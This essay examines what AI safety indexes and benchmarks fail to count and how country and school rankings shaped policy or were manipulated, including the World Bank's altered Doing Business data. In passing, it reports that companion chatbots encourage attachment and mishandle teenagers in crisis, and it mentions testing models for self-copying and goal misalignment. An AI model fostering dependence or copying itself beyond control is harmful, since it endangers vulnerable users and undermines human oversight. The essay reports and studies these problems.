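The number of users also affects the total harm a model may do, but leaderboards leave it out. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below a "good" standard in 12.5% of scenarios about suicide attempts. When they estimated the potential harm across all teenage users, the figure for the OpenAI model was about 14 times as high as the figure for the Anthropic model.

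The difference comes from ChatGPT's popularity. Dividing estimated harm by the estimated number of conversations gives about 0.34 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 5, so the OpenAI model did better per conversation. A parent choosing a chatbot needs the figure per conversation, while a health ministry needs the total. Both figures are rough because they depend on assumptions about how often teenagers use each product and on an AI grader that matched an expert's exact rating on 77% of 30 answers.

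### Harms that no benchmark reaches

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that the benchmarks in its Current Harms domain miss a great deal, including psychosis and self-harm associated with AI, wrongful deaths, the erosion of users' independent thinking, effects on education, concentration of power, and environmental damage. It calls benchmark results "a floor rather than a comprehensive picture" and expects that it has understated the extent of harm.

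Deaths and self-harm affected the July 2026 grades through the new indicator on major incidents, but the domain has no indicator for the other four harms. Nobody files an incident report when students gradually get worse at writing, and it would be hard to say which company was responsible.

Another uncounted risk is harm from AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for friendship or emotional support. Stanford HAI notes that most AI safety frameworks focus on risks such as inaccurate or toxic answers and leave out harms from a continuing relationship with a chatbot. For example, a chatbot could harm a lonely user over months by always agreeing with them and discouraging them from seeing friends, without ever producing a reply that fails a toxicity test.

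Researchers can still test for some of this. Stanford HAI describes INTIMA, a benchmark with 368 prompts of the kind people send to companion chatbots. All four models tested encouraged attachment more often than they set boundaries. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for young people, cites evaluations in which researchers simulated teenagers in crisis. Companion chatbots gave unsuitable replies in almost four out of five cases and pointed the user towards help in only one in ten. But the nine benchmarks in the AI Index's safety table and the four sets in the AI Safety Index include no dedicated test of companionship. The difficulty of measuring this risk therefore does not fully explain its omission.

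### Why makers leave risks out

Some risks go uncounted because there is no data, as with the AI Index's dimensions of fairness, privacy and explainability. More research could help with these, but record-keeping can't produce statistics on a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

In other cases the data exist, but companies keep them secret. The Future of Life Institute would like to assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft. Companies rarely disclose this, so the institute looks at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. This is a poor substitute, because a company could test its model's hacking skills thoroughly and still have weak defences against theft.

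Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined how common such omissions are. They read 186 reports that developers published when they released models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders, and interviewed developers. Developers reported little about social impacts, often superficially, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining. Outsiders covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but only developers can say with authority where their data came from, what training cost or how they treat the workers who label data and moderate content. In the interviews, developers gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped sell a product or rules required them. Disclosure laws might therefore fill this gap, which better benchmarks won't do.

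Safety tests can also miss risks that depend on the user. Advice on cutting calories may help one user and endanger another who has an eating disorder, so a test that contains only the question can't show whether the answer is safe. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) criticises most safety evaluations for testing isolated prompts and replies without considering who is using the system and why. In the review by Yu and colleagues, 143 of the 210 benchmarks use a single exchange. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a study of measures used in AI ethics, finds a significant gap between where researchers measure and where people come to harm.

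People also disagree about what counts as harm. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) argues that no systematic or agreed list of harms exists, and Reuel and colleagues found no widely accepted one for social impacts. Even with a list, people would rate the same response differently. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which men rated a set of responses as less toxic than women did. When a benchmark settles such differences by majority vote, the single label it produces may leave out the view of the people most exposed to the harm.

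Some omissions are a deliberate division of labour. Reuel and colleagues focused on matters within a developer's control, so they left out effects on inequality, trust and the concentration of authority, which depend on how people deploy a model. The *International AI Safety Report* likewise left some subjects to other bodies, which works only if those bodies cover them.

The last cause is the index maker's priorities. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) lists the risks from AI ethics research and AI safety research separately. The ethics list includes misinformation and harms from talking to chatbots, while the safety list includes poor monitoring and systems that pursue goals their designers didn't intend. A careful team from either tradition could still produce an index that the other finds badly incomplete. The Future of Life Institute's index has a domain for existential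 safety but none for social effects. Its reviewers made a similar complaint about companies, and one found "no discussion of how risks are chosen" in the companies' assessments.

A risk often goes uncounted for several reasons at once. Companies keep much of the data on AI's environmental harms private, there is no agreed way to report these harms, and many safety researchers think they belong to another field. A law requiring companies to disclose the data would solve only the first of these problems.

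### When leaving a risk out is reasonable

Grading a risk badly can be worse than leaving it ungraded. To grade a company on its effect on education, reviewers would have to separate one chatbot's influence from everything else that happens in schools. They would probably end up grading something easier to measure, such as whether the company has an education policy, and readers would take the grade as evidence about the effect on students. The Future of Life Institute defends its selection on similar grounds, saying it focused on areas where it could identify meaningful differences between companies.

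Narrow tests can also be better. BBQ, the benchmark of social bias, supplies about 96% of the bias questions in the study by Prandi and colleagues. Its makers could examine stereotypes in depth because they didn't also try to cover weapons. Some gaps are unavoidable in any case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that benchmarks fail to capture risks that arise when people use AI in new fields or for new tasks.

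These arguments are stronger for a single benchmark than for a summary report. Few people would mistake BBQ for a measure of overall safety, but a reader who sees one grade under the title "AI Safety Index" may well assume that it covers the important risks. Also, if every maker leaves out the same difficult subject for the same good reason, nobody measures it. Makers can reduce the danger with little effort by listing their omissions next to the headline score, where readers who never open the methodology will see them.

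### Extreme and diffuse harms

Benchmarks and incident counts work best for harms that happen often, occur in a single reply or event, and have a clear culprit. They are poorly suited to extreme future risks, which haven't happened yet, and to diffuse present harms, which are spread across many events and have no clear culprit.

Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an AI disaster that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year (10,000,000 / 10,000), but in almost every year no disaster will be recorded. Now suppose that each of 700 million users loses one hour a year to mistakes caused by relying on chatbots. That adds up to 700 million hours, or about 80,000 years, yet there may be no case serious enough for an incident database. The numbers in both examples are invented, but they show how a large harm can go unrecorded in the usual indicators.

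Ease of scoring seems to explain which risks get covered at least as well as a preference for present or future harms does. In the study by Prandi and colleagues, the best-covered subjects were hallucination and bias, which are present harms that are easy to test with questions that have a right answer. Companionship and effects on education are also present harms, but the makers of the main indexes gave them far less attention. This complicates the common argument that attention to extreme risks crowds out present harms, or the reverse.

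Extreme risks may be easier to add to indicator reports than slow changes in how people think, learn or form relationships. Researchers can test whether a model has the abilities a disaster would require, such as copying itself to another computer, before any disaster occurs, and they have begun to do so with six recent benchmarks on human control. To measure the slow changes, they would have to follow people rather than models, probably for years, and companies would have replaced the models many times by then.

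## Did rankings change government policy in economics and development?

The risks a report leaves out matter more if it changes people's behaviour, because people may then neglect them. Researchers have studied such effects for much longer with country rankings than with AI reports. They use the term "global performance indicator" for a public rating or ranking that aims to influence countries' policies. Even in this field, the effect on policy is "often assumed yet rarely demonstrated", according to *Process Tracing the Policy Impact of ‘Indicators’* (2019).

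*The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) is one of the fullest attempts to show that rankings change government policy. It examines the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking through statistics on reforms, an experiment with investors and a case study of India.

### How the Bank ranked countries

The World Bank, which lends money to developing countries and advises their governments, used to rank economies by their business rules. The ranking eventually covered 190 economies, and the Bank dropped it in 2021 after a scandal over altered data.

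The last editions covered ten topics, such as starting a business, getting a construction permit and paying taxes. Each topic had several indicators. Starting a business had four: the number of procedures, the days they took, what they cost, and the minimum capital an owner had to pay in. The Bank converted each figure into a score from 0 to 100:

Score = 100 × (worst − country's figure) / (worst − best)

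Here "worst" and "best" are fixed reference points. For time, they were 100 days and half a day. The Bank averaged the scores within each topic, then averaged the ten topic scores and ranked countries by the result. Earlier editions instead averaged each country's relative position on the topics.

India, for example, adopted a reform to cut the time for registering a business from 27 days to 1. If the Bank recorded the full change, India's score for time would rise from 73.4 to 99.5. Time was one of four indicators in one of ten topics, so the overall score would rise by 26.1 / 40, or about 0.65 points. Many countries had similar scores, so even this small increase could move India up several places.

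The Bank assumed that companies do better under "fewer, cheaper, and simpler regulations", so, with a few exceptions, it rewarded any change that cut the time or cost of doing business. It did not try to measure how regulations benefit workers, neighbours or anyone else outside the company.

### Influence without a mandate

The Bank has no explicit mandate over how countries regulate companies, as Knowledge at Wharton pointed out in an interview with Simmons and Kelley. It could already attach conditions to loans and offer advice. A ranking also let it change what other people thought of a government, and Doshi and colleagues argue that governments responded mainly to those people.

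A government that expects foreign investors to check the ranking has a reason to improve its position, even if few investors actually check it. Pressure can also come from voters and local companies, who know how much red tape they face but seldom know whether other countries have less. The ranking lets them compare, and opposition parties can campaign on a low rank.

Rankings can also change policy from within the government. Some indicators are specific enough that a bad result reflects on one ministry, or even one minister, and officials may want to improve it before the next edition for the sake of their careers. A leader who already wants reform can use a bad rank against officials or monopolies that resist it.

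The Bank published ranks partly for these reasons. Its staff wrote in 2005, "Once you start keeping score everyone wants to win." Within a year of the first rankings, leaders of several countries, including Algeria, Malawi and Mali, had reportedly asked the Bank how to improve their rank rather than for general advice on regulation.

The ranking also received far more media attention than similar indexes. Doshi and colleagues searched more than 50,000 online media sources for mentions of it and seven others. Between 2010 and 2017, it received 65% of the mentions, and the runner-up, the Global Competitiveness Index, received 16%.

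Doshi and colleagues found 51 English-language news stories from 2016 that quoted senior officials from 26 countries on the index. For half of those countries, an official publicly committed to a target rank. Indonesia's president wanted to go from 109th to 40th, and Russia's president had set a target of 20th by 2018. But the search only picked out officials who mentioned the index, so it doesn't show how many governments ignored it.

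### Did reform speed up after 2006?

Starting a business did get easier. In 2002, 13% of countries required fewer than six procedures, and by 2014 half did. It is hard to tell how much of this would have happened anyway, since deregulation was already popular with economists and governments.

The Bank introduced its ranking in stages. It put data on 110 countries online in 2002, published a report on 145 countries in 2004, added lists of the best and worst performers in 2005, and ranked every country it covered in 2006. Doshi and colleagues took 2006 as the dividing line and tested whether the four indicators for starting a business improved faster from then on. In simplified form, their model for cost is:

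log(cost this year) = a + ρ × log(cost last year) + β × Ranked + γ × year + controls

"Ranked" is 0 before 2006 and 1 from 2006 onwards, so β measures the extra change once the rankings were public. Each country has its own constant a. The controls include national income, economic growth, democracy and World Bank loans. The term γ × year allows for a steady trend, and Doshi and colleagues ran the model both with and without it. The table converts their values of β into percentages.

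| Requirement for starting a business | Change from 2006, ignoring any trend | Change from 2006, allowing for a trend |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital | −9.7% | 0.0% |
| Cost | −10.9% | −5.1% |
| Number of procedures | −3.5% | −1.9% |
| Days | −8.2% | −3.2% |

The trend accounts for at least half of the apparent effect on cost and days, and all of the apparent effect on capital. Of the four results in the last column, only those for cost and procedures are statistically significant, and only at the lenient 10% level.

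Doshi and colleagues call the effects modest. For a country with ten procedures, 1.9% is about a fifth of one procedure. But each year's figure also depends on the previous year's, so a lasting effect would build up to β / (1 − ρ). For cost, that is −0.0522 / (1 − 0.686) = −0.166, a reduction of about 15%. For procedures, it is about 9%, or nearly one procedure in ten. These long-run figures are even less certain than the estimates they are based on.

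A bigger problem is that the model treats every country as ranked from the same year, so there is no unranked group for comparison. Anything else that encouraged deregulation worldwide at about that time could produce the same pattern. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency that began work in 2004, may have had this effect because it uses some of the Bank's business indicators when it awards grants. A poor country that cut its start-up costs in 2006 may have done so more to get a grant than to improve its rank.

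The ranking's gradual introduction has the opposite effect. If governments began to respond when the Bank published the first data or the list of worst performers, the model would miss the part of the ranking's influence that came before 2006. The before-and-after comparison is therefore consistent with publishing ranks having a small effect, but a sceptic would need other evidence to be persuaded.

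### Governments with reform committees

By 2015, according to the Bank, more than 50 governments had committees that used its indicators to plan reforms. Doshi and colleagues compared these countries with the rest over 2007–2014. The two groups were similar in income, growth, World Bank loans, type of government and initial rank.

| | With a committee | Without a committee |
|---|---|---|
| Reforms per year | 2.7 | 1.2 |
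| Change in rank, 2007–2014 | Up 11 places | Down 13 places |
| Places gained per reform, in the next year | 1.03 | 0.55 |

Part of the contrast in the middle row is automatic, because one country can only rise in a ranking if another falls. With normalised ranks, the rise is 10 and the fall is 5.

This evidence doesn't establish that the committees caused the reforms. Doshi and colleagues knew which committees existed in 2015 but not when governments had formed them, so some may have come after the reforms. A government that was keen to deregulate would also be more likely both to set up a committee and to pass reforms, with or without a ranking.

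The last row is more informative, since enthusiasm for deregulation doesn't explain why countries with committees rose almost twice as many places for the same number of reforms. Doshi and colleagues think that these governments chose their reforms with the ranking in mind. The Bank helped governments do so. In February 2008, Albania asked it to review a draft law protecting investors and passed the law a month later, and the Bank's team received over 160 queries from countries in the year to October 2014. Another possible explanation is that a small reform is worth more places where many countries have similar scores, and the model's adjustment for the previous year's rank may not fully correct for this.

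Most of this evidence comes from the Bank, which had an interest in showing that its ranking worked. In *Chart of the Week #3*, a critique of the index, Sandefur and Wadhwa write that the Bank "boasts" of countries designing reforms to improve their rank. The claim may still be true, but the Bank's interest is a reason to want evidence from other sources.

### Do investors respond to a rank?

Countries with better ranks attract more foreign investment, but investors might be responding to the business conditions that the rank is supposed to measure rather than to the rank itself. To separate the two effects, Doshi and colleagues ran an experiment with 150 investment professionals in the United States, all with more than five years' experience.

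Each participant read about an unnamed emerging economy with 7% growth, 6% inflation, 10% unemployment and an income of $6,000 per person. The figures were India's. One group received only these facts. A second also learned that the country ranked 30th for ease of doing business, and a third that it ranked 130th. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to recommend investing there.

| Comparison | Difference in rating | Difference after adjusting for participants' background and assumptions |
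|---|---|---|
| Rank of 30 over rank of 130 | 1.13 (p = 0.001) | 1.11 (p = 0.004) |
| No rank over rank of 130 | 0.98 (p = 0.002) | 0.59 (p = 0.096) |
| Rank of 30 over no rank | 0.15 (p = 0.68) | 0.40 (p = 0.33) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the rank had no effect. Everyone saw the same facts about the economy, and the rank each person saw was assigned at random, so the first row is good evidence that a rank alone can change an investor's opinion.

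The other rows suggest that most of the effect is a penalty for a bad rank. Participants who saw a rank of 30 were barely more enthusiastic than those who saw no rank, though the sample is too small to rule out a benefit from a good rank, which could plausibly be as large as 0.87 points. The penalty is also less certain than Doshi and colleagues suggest. They write that it was significant at the 1% level in all four of their statistical tests, but their table gives p = 0.096 for the test that adjusts for background. In practice, governments couldn't choose to go unranked, so the comparison between 30 and 130 is the relevant one for them.

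The experiment probably exaggerates how much ranks matter in real decisions. Participants had only four other facts, whereas a real investor can read the country's accounts, talk to companies there and hire a lawyer. Doshi and colleagues say that their result doesn't prove that a better rank increases investment. The result does make it more reasonable for governments to believe in such a link, and that belief alone may lead them to act.

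### The ranking in Indian politics

All these routes operated in India, which Doshi and colleagues studied without using World Bank sources. Narendra Modi campaigned on India's poor rank before he became prime minister in 2014. In office, he promised to raise it from 130th to 50th and later to 30th, and he mentioned this goal on almost every foreign trip for three years. He argued that tax breaks don't attract investors, who first want to know that their money is safe.

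About a month after Modi announced the initiative, the department in charge published 46 proposals that followed the Bank's indicators almost exactly. This is perhaps the best evidence in the case study that the rankings changed policy. A government that simply wanted to help companies could have chosen many other reforms, so its list would be unlikely to match the Bank's so closely by coincidence.

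The central government then copied the method. With the Bank's help, it scored India's states on a 98-point plan and publicly praised or criticised them. Before an election in Bihar, the finance minister pointed out that Bihar ranked 21st and Gujarat, which Modi used to run, ranked first. "The economy speaks through statistics and not through debate," he said. In one edition, seven of the top ten states had governments led by Modi's party. Those governments may have cooperated more, or the central government may have used the ranking to reward its allies.

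There is some evidence that voters care about such comparisons. In a separate experiment, Doshi and colleagues told Indian citizens that their country ranked 130th and varied what they said about China's rank. When participants heard that China ranked high, they considered a high rank for India more important.

After India climbed 30 places and reached the top 100 for the first time, Modi gave a major speech about it. His chief opponent, Rahul Gandhi, replied that the government should ask Indians whether business had become easier for them.

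A case study can't show what would have happened without the ranking. Doshi and colleagues accept that Modi would have been a reformer anyway, and they credit the index with "giving content" to his ambitions. On this reading, the ranking influenced which reforms India chose more than whether it reformed.

### Aid donors and corruption

The Bank is rich and powerful, so governments might have listened to it without a ranking. The Aid Transparency Index is a useful comparison because its publisher, Publish What You Fund, is a small British campaign group with no money to offer and no authority over anyone. It rates aid donors on how much they disclose about their spending. The 2020 edition rated 47 donors on 35 indicators, according to *The promise* (Weaver, 2020), an article for the group's website.

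Honig and Weaver's *A Race to the Top?* (2019) used data from 2006 to 2013 and more than 150 interviews to compare donors' transparency before and after the Aid Transparency Index included them. It concluded that the index changed what some donors published, and that it did so mainly by influencing people inside the aid agencies through professional norms, learning and pressure from colleagues elsewhere. Public outrage had little effect.

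Honig and Weaver stress that the donors' responses varied widely, so an average effect would be a poor guide to how any particular agency would react. Unlike the comparison of business reforms around 2006, their interviews could reveal why an agency had changed. But officials explaining their own decisions may give an index more or less credit than it deserves.

A well-publicized ranking can also fail to change policy. *Third-Party Policymakers and the Limits of the Influence of Indicators* (Lee and Matanock, 2020) found that Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index, one of the best-known country rankings, received a lot of media coverage but did not influence donor governments' decisions about aid. Lee and Matanock had expected donors to use the index as a common standard and to cut or change aid to countries that scored badly.

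The corruption index may still affect the countries it ranks, since they may worry about investors or their reputation. Lee and Matanock tested only whether aid donors would impose a material penalty for a bad score. Donors have many reasons to give aid, including trade and military alliances, and a bad score apparently didn't outweigh them.

The result might be different if a rule tied aid to the score. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Performance Over Promises* describes such a rule at the Millennium Challenge Corporation. A country has to score above a fixed level on another corruption indicator, from the World Bank Institute, and above the median for its income group on ten of 20 other indicators. Most countries that meet the criteria receive a grant, typically of more than $100 million. Officials have much less freedom to overlook a bad score under this rule. It guarantees that the indicator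 affects who gets aid, but showing that countries reduce corruption in order to qualify would take further evidence.

### A better score, a new law or a stronger economy

The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, which assesses the Bank's own work, reviewed the ranking in *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*. The review contains evidence on several outcomes that are easy to confuse. A country's score can improve without a change in its law, and its law can change without benefiting its economy.

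Many governments set targets for their ranking. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group lists targets such as the top 40 for Indonesia, the top 50 for Morocco and the top 20 for Russia. A country can rise without changing any law if other countries do worse or if the Bank revises its method. It can also try to persuade the Bank to count more of what it has done, as Indian officials did when they lobbied the Bank's team for a better score and presented a list of their measures to cut red tape.

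The review includes a chart of legal reforms that the Bank tracked in the 2010 to 2020 editions, but it counts only positive national reforms, so it leaves out reversals and anything that cities or regions did. The Bank also celebrated "top reformers", the countries with the most measured reforms. This ignores how much each reform matters, as does the count of AI laws in Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool. Still, the overall movement was real. Doshi and colleagues subtracted the reforms that made things worse and found a net gain of 1.6 reforms per country per year.

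A new law may still make little difference to companies. Doshi and colleagues cite a study by Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett that compared the Bank's indicators with its surveys of companies. It found that the rankings, which describe formal rules, were largely unrelated to what companies experienced. In some countries ranked low for construction permits, companies got their permits faster than in countries ranked high.

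Evidence on the economy is weaker still. The link between ranks and foreign investment could come from the rank, from better regulation or from something else that successful countries have in common. India rose 30 places as its growth slowed to a three-year low, which shows that a government can have a celebrated improvement in rank while its economy worsens. The slowdown doesn't show that the reforms failed, because the government had also just withdrawn most of the country's banknotes and introduced a new sales tax, and growth might have been lower without the reforms.

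### When rankings seem to work

The business ranking and the aid index seem to have changed policy, while the corruption index did not change donors' decisions. Four conditions could explain the difference. None of the studies varied them one at a time, so they are hypotheses, but researchers can test each one with other rankings.

A clear rank should have more influence than the data behind it. The requests for help that followed the first rankings support this, but the small change in 2006 supports it only weakly, because much of the data was already public. A publisher could test it properly by releasing the same data about everyone but ranking only some at first. If the ranked group improves no faster than the others, the rank adds little to the influence of the data.

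The reforms also have to be easy for whoever decides on them. A government can shorten a registration process by decree, but it can't quickly build honest courts or better roads. Doshi and colleagues suggest that the index appealed to governments partly because it looked like an easier way to attract capital than fighting corruption or building expensive infrastructure. If ease matters, rated parties should improve first on the indicators that one office can change in a few weeks, and hardly at all on the difficult or expensive ones. A publisher can check this using past editions of its own report.

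A ranking can change policy only if the rated party cares about an audience that reads it. For business rules, that audience was mainly investors and voters, and for aid transparency it was other professionals in the field. Researchers can test an audience's reaction by showing people different ranks for the same country, as in the investor experiment. They should also check real decisions, as Lee and Matanock did, because an audience may notice a bad score and not act on it.

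Finally, an indicator probably influences policy more if it dominates its field. When several rankings compete, a government with a bad rank can point to a better one, which was harder when a single index had 65% of the attention. If this is right, rated parties should respond less where well-known rankings disagree about them. This is the least tested of the four conditions, and the corruption index suggests that even a famous ranking needs an audience willing to act on the score.

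## What went wrong when the numbers became targets?

By 2017, a country's place in the Doing Business ranking mattered enough for senior Chinese officials to raise it repeatedly with the World Bank's president. The makers of a ranking want this attention because it can lead governments to reform. But it also gives governments a reason to try to raise their scores without reforming, and the makers a reason to keep important governments happy.

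### How the World Bank altered its own ranking

In January 2021, the Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate improper changes to two editions of the ranking. The firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), drew on 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees.

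China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition, and its officials complained that this did not reflect their reforms. At the time, the Bank was asking its member countries, including China, for more capital. The draft of the 2018 edition ranked China 85th, even though its score had risen, because countries with similar scores had improved more.

Aides to Jim Yong Kim, the Bank's president, asked how to raise the rank, and Kristalina Georgieva, its chief executive, later took over the matter. Machen and colleagues describe three options the Bank considered.

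| Option | Effect on China's rank | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Add Hong Kong's data to China's | 70th | Georgieva rejected it for political reasons |
| Use only the better result of Beijing and Shanghai | Higher, but similar countries would also rise | Staff found it unworkable |
| Change three data points for China | 78th | The Bank published it |

A small group of managers chose which data points to change. They looked for judgements that were open to reasonable question and could be changed with the "least damage" to the rest of the report. One of these judgements concerned a Chinese law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect and no other country had one like it, so the managers could give China more credit without affecting any other country's score. The three changes added nearly one point out of 100, which moved China up seven places, back to 78th.

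An auditor who looked only at the judgement about secured loans might have accepted it. The managers were wrong to reopen it because they wanted a particular rank. Any index that depends on expert judgement can be manipulated in this way, especially if many scores are close together.

Machen and colleagues found no evidence proving that Kim directly ordered improper changes. Georgieva denied asking Simeon Djankov, a founder of the ranking and her adviser at the time, to get involved, and Djankov denied any role in revising the report. The investigators found the staff who contradicted them more credible. Georgieva, who by 2021 was head of the International Monetary Fund, rejected the findings about her, and the Fund's board decided that the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly. Machen and colleagues say they do not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct.

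In the 2020 edition, the pressure came from inside the Bank. A draft list of the most improved countries ranked Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Machen and colleagues report that Djankov, by then a director, told the team to find a way to move Jordan out of first place. An employee travelled to Jordan to check its reforms and reported that the data were correct. The team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead, by adding a point for its treatment of debts and lowering the recorded time companies took to comply with a new tax.

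Djankov suspected Azerbaijan's government of influencing the private experts who supplied the data. The final report left out three of the country's reforms, even though the team had confirmed most of the data, and this lowered its score by nearly two points. He also brought forward a change to how the Bank scored minority investor protection after hearing that it would hurt Azerbaijan. The change lowered many other countries' scores too. Djankov told the investigators that omitting the reforms was correct and that the new method was more accurate, but accepted that he may have been wrong to introduce it without warning.

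Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* reported that China should have ranked 85th in the 2018 edition. It also reported that, in the 2020 edition, Saudi Arabia should not have been the most improved economy and Azerbaijan should have been among the ten most improved.

### Why nobody stopped it

Nine of 15 staff said in an internal audit that managers had pressed them to manipulate data, NDTV reported. Employees on short contracts feared losing their jobs and, in some cases, their right to stay in the United States. According to Machen and colleagues, the team raised its concerns with the managers of the Bank's research department only after Djankov had left.

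The team also had few written rules to appeal to. Staff believed that the Bank should not announce a new method and apply it in the same edition, but none of them could produce a document that said so. Djankov defended omitting Azerbaijan's reforms by citing an unwritten "Uzbekistan Protocol" for suspicious reforms. Some of his colleagues had never heard of this protocol.

The Bank's paid advisory work made the problem worse. It sold advice to middle- and high-income countries on improving their business climate, then published a ranking that showed whether they had improved. Saudi Arabia had bought a lot of this advice, and Djankov had predicted in a speech there that it would improve the country's results. Machen and colleagues write that such contracts can create the impression of a "pay-to-play scheme", but they do not show that any country bought a rank. Even without a bribe, though,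 the Bank has a motive to find improvement if it wants to prove that its advice works.

An outside panel of economists had been reviewing the *Doing Business* method at the same time (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021). The panel urged the World Bank to stop selling advice to some countries on how to improve their rank, according to Bloomberg (2021).

The Bank took more than a year to end the ranking. Staff reported the irregularities in June 2020, and management paused the next edition. That December, the World Bank (2020) published corrections and still expected to release a 2021 edition within months. It ended the series on September 16, 2021, the day it released the WilmerHale report, saying that trust in its research "is vital" (World Bank (2021)). Paul Romer, the economist who had been responsible for the 2017 edition, writes in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that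 the affair vindicated his concern about how easily someone could manipulate the ranks.

### What law schools did to raise their rank

Governments had to change a law or persuade the Bank to count a reform. American law schools had more direct control over their numbers, because the *U.S. News & World Report* ranking used measures such as students' test scores and graduates' employment. Espeland and Sauder's *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) draws on well over a hundred interviews with deans, other administrators and faculty to examine what the schools did.

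The rankings were self-fulfilling partly because of a reputation survey, which made up 40% of a school's score. The survey asked academics, lawyers and judges to rate nearly 200 schools, most of which they hardly knew. Last year's rank was an easy guide, so a school that had slipped for a trivial reason could receive lower ratings, which then lowered its next rank. Applicants with high test scores also tended to choose the higher-ranked of two similar schools, which widened the gap between them.

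Measuring schools on a common scale changed how they judged themselves. A school that trained local students for public service and admitted promising applicants with modest scores now appeared worse than one that prepared graduates for large corporate firms, rather than just different from it.

Schools responded to the details of the formula. *U.S. News* used the median score on the law school admission test, which is the score of the student in the middle. Suppose five students have scores of 150, 155, 160, 165 and 170, so the median is 160. If the school replaces the student who scored 150 with one who scored 158, the median stays at 160. If it replaces the student who scored 155 with one who scored 161, the median rises to 161. The first change adds eight points to the class's total score and the second adds six, but only the second helps the school's rank.

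Administrators described shifting scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high scores. Some schools placed applicants with weaker scores in part-time programmes, which the ranking did not count at the time, or gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs to improve the employment figures. Manheim and Garrabrant would call the temporary jobs a causal failure, because the school raised its employment figures without improving anyone's prospects.

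Interviews are good evidence that these practices existed and that administrators connected them with the ranking, but weaker evidence of how common each practice was. A dean may also find it convenient to blame a magazine for an unpopular decision. Still, people at schools of very different rank described similar pressures, and many disliked what they were doing, so such excuses are less likely to explain most of the evidence.

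### How two development goals became narrower

A target can do damage even if nobody games it. The Millennium Development Goals, which followed a United Nations summit in 2000, were eight aims, most with numerical targets for 2015. In *The Power of Numbers* (2014), Sakiko Fukuda-Parr, Alicia Ely Yamin and Joshua Greenstein collected case studies of what happened to broad ambitions once they became a short list of numbers.

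Maternal health is one of their clearest cases. At a 1994 conference in Cairo, governments agreed on a wide programme of reproductive health, which included contraception, sexually transmitted infections and people's freedom to decide whether and when to have children. The Millennium Development Goal on maternal health began with a single target, to cut women's death rate from pregnancy and childbirth by three-quarters from its 1990 level. A government could make progress on this while refusing contraception to unmarried women. Many poor countries also lacked reliable death records, so officials relied heavily on a substitute, the share of births with a skilled attendant.

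Something similar happened in education. In Dakar in 2000, governments adopted six education goals, including better care for young children, higher adult literacy and better teaching. The Millennium target was for every child to complete primary school. One of its official indicators was literacy among young people, but enrolment was easier to track and received more attention. A child who sat in an overcrowded class and learned almost nothing raised the enrolment rate as much as a child who learned to read.

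Fukuda-Parr and colleagues argue that the numbers changed how people understood development as well as where they directed money and effort. It is hard to separate the effect of the numbers from the politics behind them. Several governments and religious groups already opposed reproductive rights, so negotiators might have dropped the subject even from a goal without numbers. In 2007, the UN added a target for universal access to reproductive health, which suggests that a numerical framework could include the wider aim once enough governments accepted it. Politics explains the education case less well, since few governments openly opposed better teaching, but it was harder to measure than attendance.

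### The price of a year of life in the Human Development Index

The UN Development Programme created the Human Development Index in 1990 so that governments would look beyond national income. It combines life expectancy, education and income. Since 2010, the formula has been:

HDI = (H × E × I)^(1/3)

Here H, E and I are scores between 0 and 1 for health, education and income. In the 2010 edition, a life expectancy of 20 years gave a health score of zero, and an income of $163 per person gave an income score of zero. The income score rose with the logarithm of income, so each extra dollar raised the score less in a richer country.

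The economist Martin Ravallion asked what this implied about trade-offs. In *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), he calculated how much extra annual income would make up for the loss of one year of life expectancy and leave the index unchanged. For small changes, the answer is:

Value of a year = Y × ln(Y / 163) / (L − 20)

Y is income per person and L is life expectancy. The education score cancels out.

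| Country in the 2010 index | Income per person | Life expectancy | Implied value of one more year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | $176 | 47 | 176 × 0.077 / 27 = $0.50 |
| Qatar | $79,426 | 76 | 79,426 × 6.19 / 56 = about $8,800 |

If Zimbabwe's life expectancy had fallen by a year, an extra 50 cents of income per person would have kept its index score about the same. That is 0.3% of income, compared with 11% in Qatar. A poor country whose health system was collapsing could therefore rise in the index with very little economic growth.

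The old formula took a plain average of the three scores, and the UN changed it partly so that a good result in one area could not fully offset a bad result in another. Under the old formula and its limits, a year of life was worth about a tenth of annual income everywhere, or roughly $18 in Zimbabwe. The new formula reduced this to 50 cents because it multiplies the scores. Zimbabwe's income was so close to the floor that its income score was nearly zero, so a tiny gain in income raised that score by a large proportion.

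The result also depends on the income floor, which is an arbitrary limit. The UN has since set it at $100. With the same data for Zimbabwe, the implied value becomes 176 × ln(1.76) / 27, or about $3.70, which is more than seven times the earlier figure.

Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi, who worked on the 2010 index, replied in *The HDI 2010: New Controversies, Old Critiques* (2011) that the index measures people's capabilities, meaning what they can do and be, and does not put a price on life. A low dollar figure for a poor country means that a dollar expands what people can do far more there.

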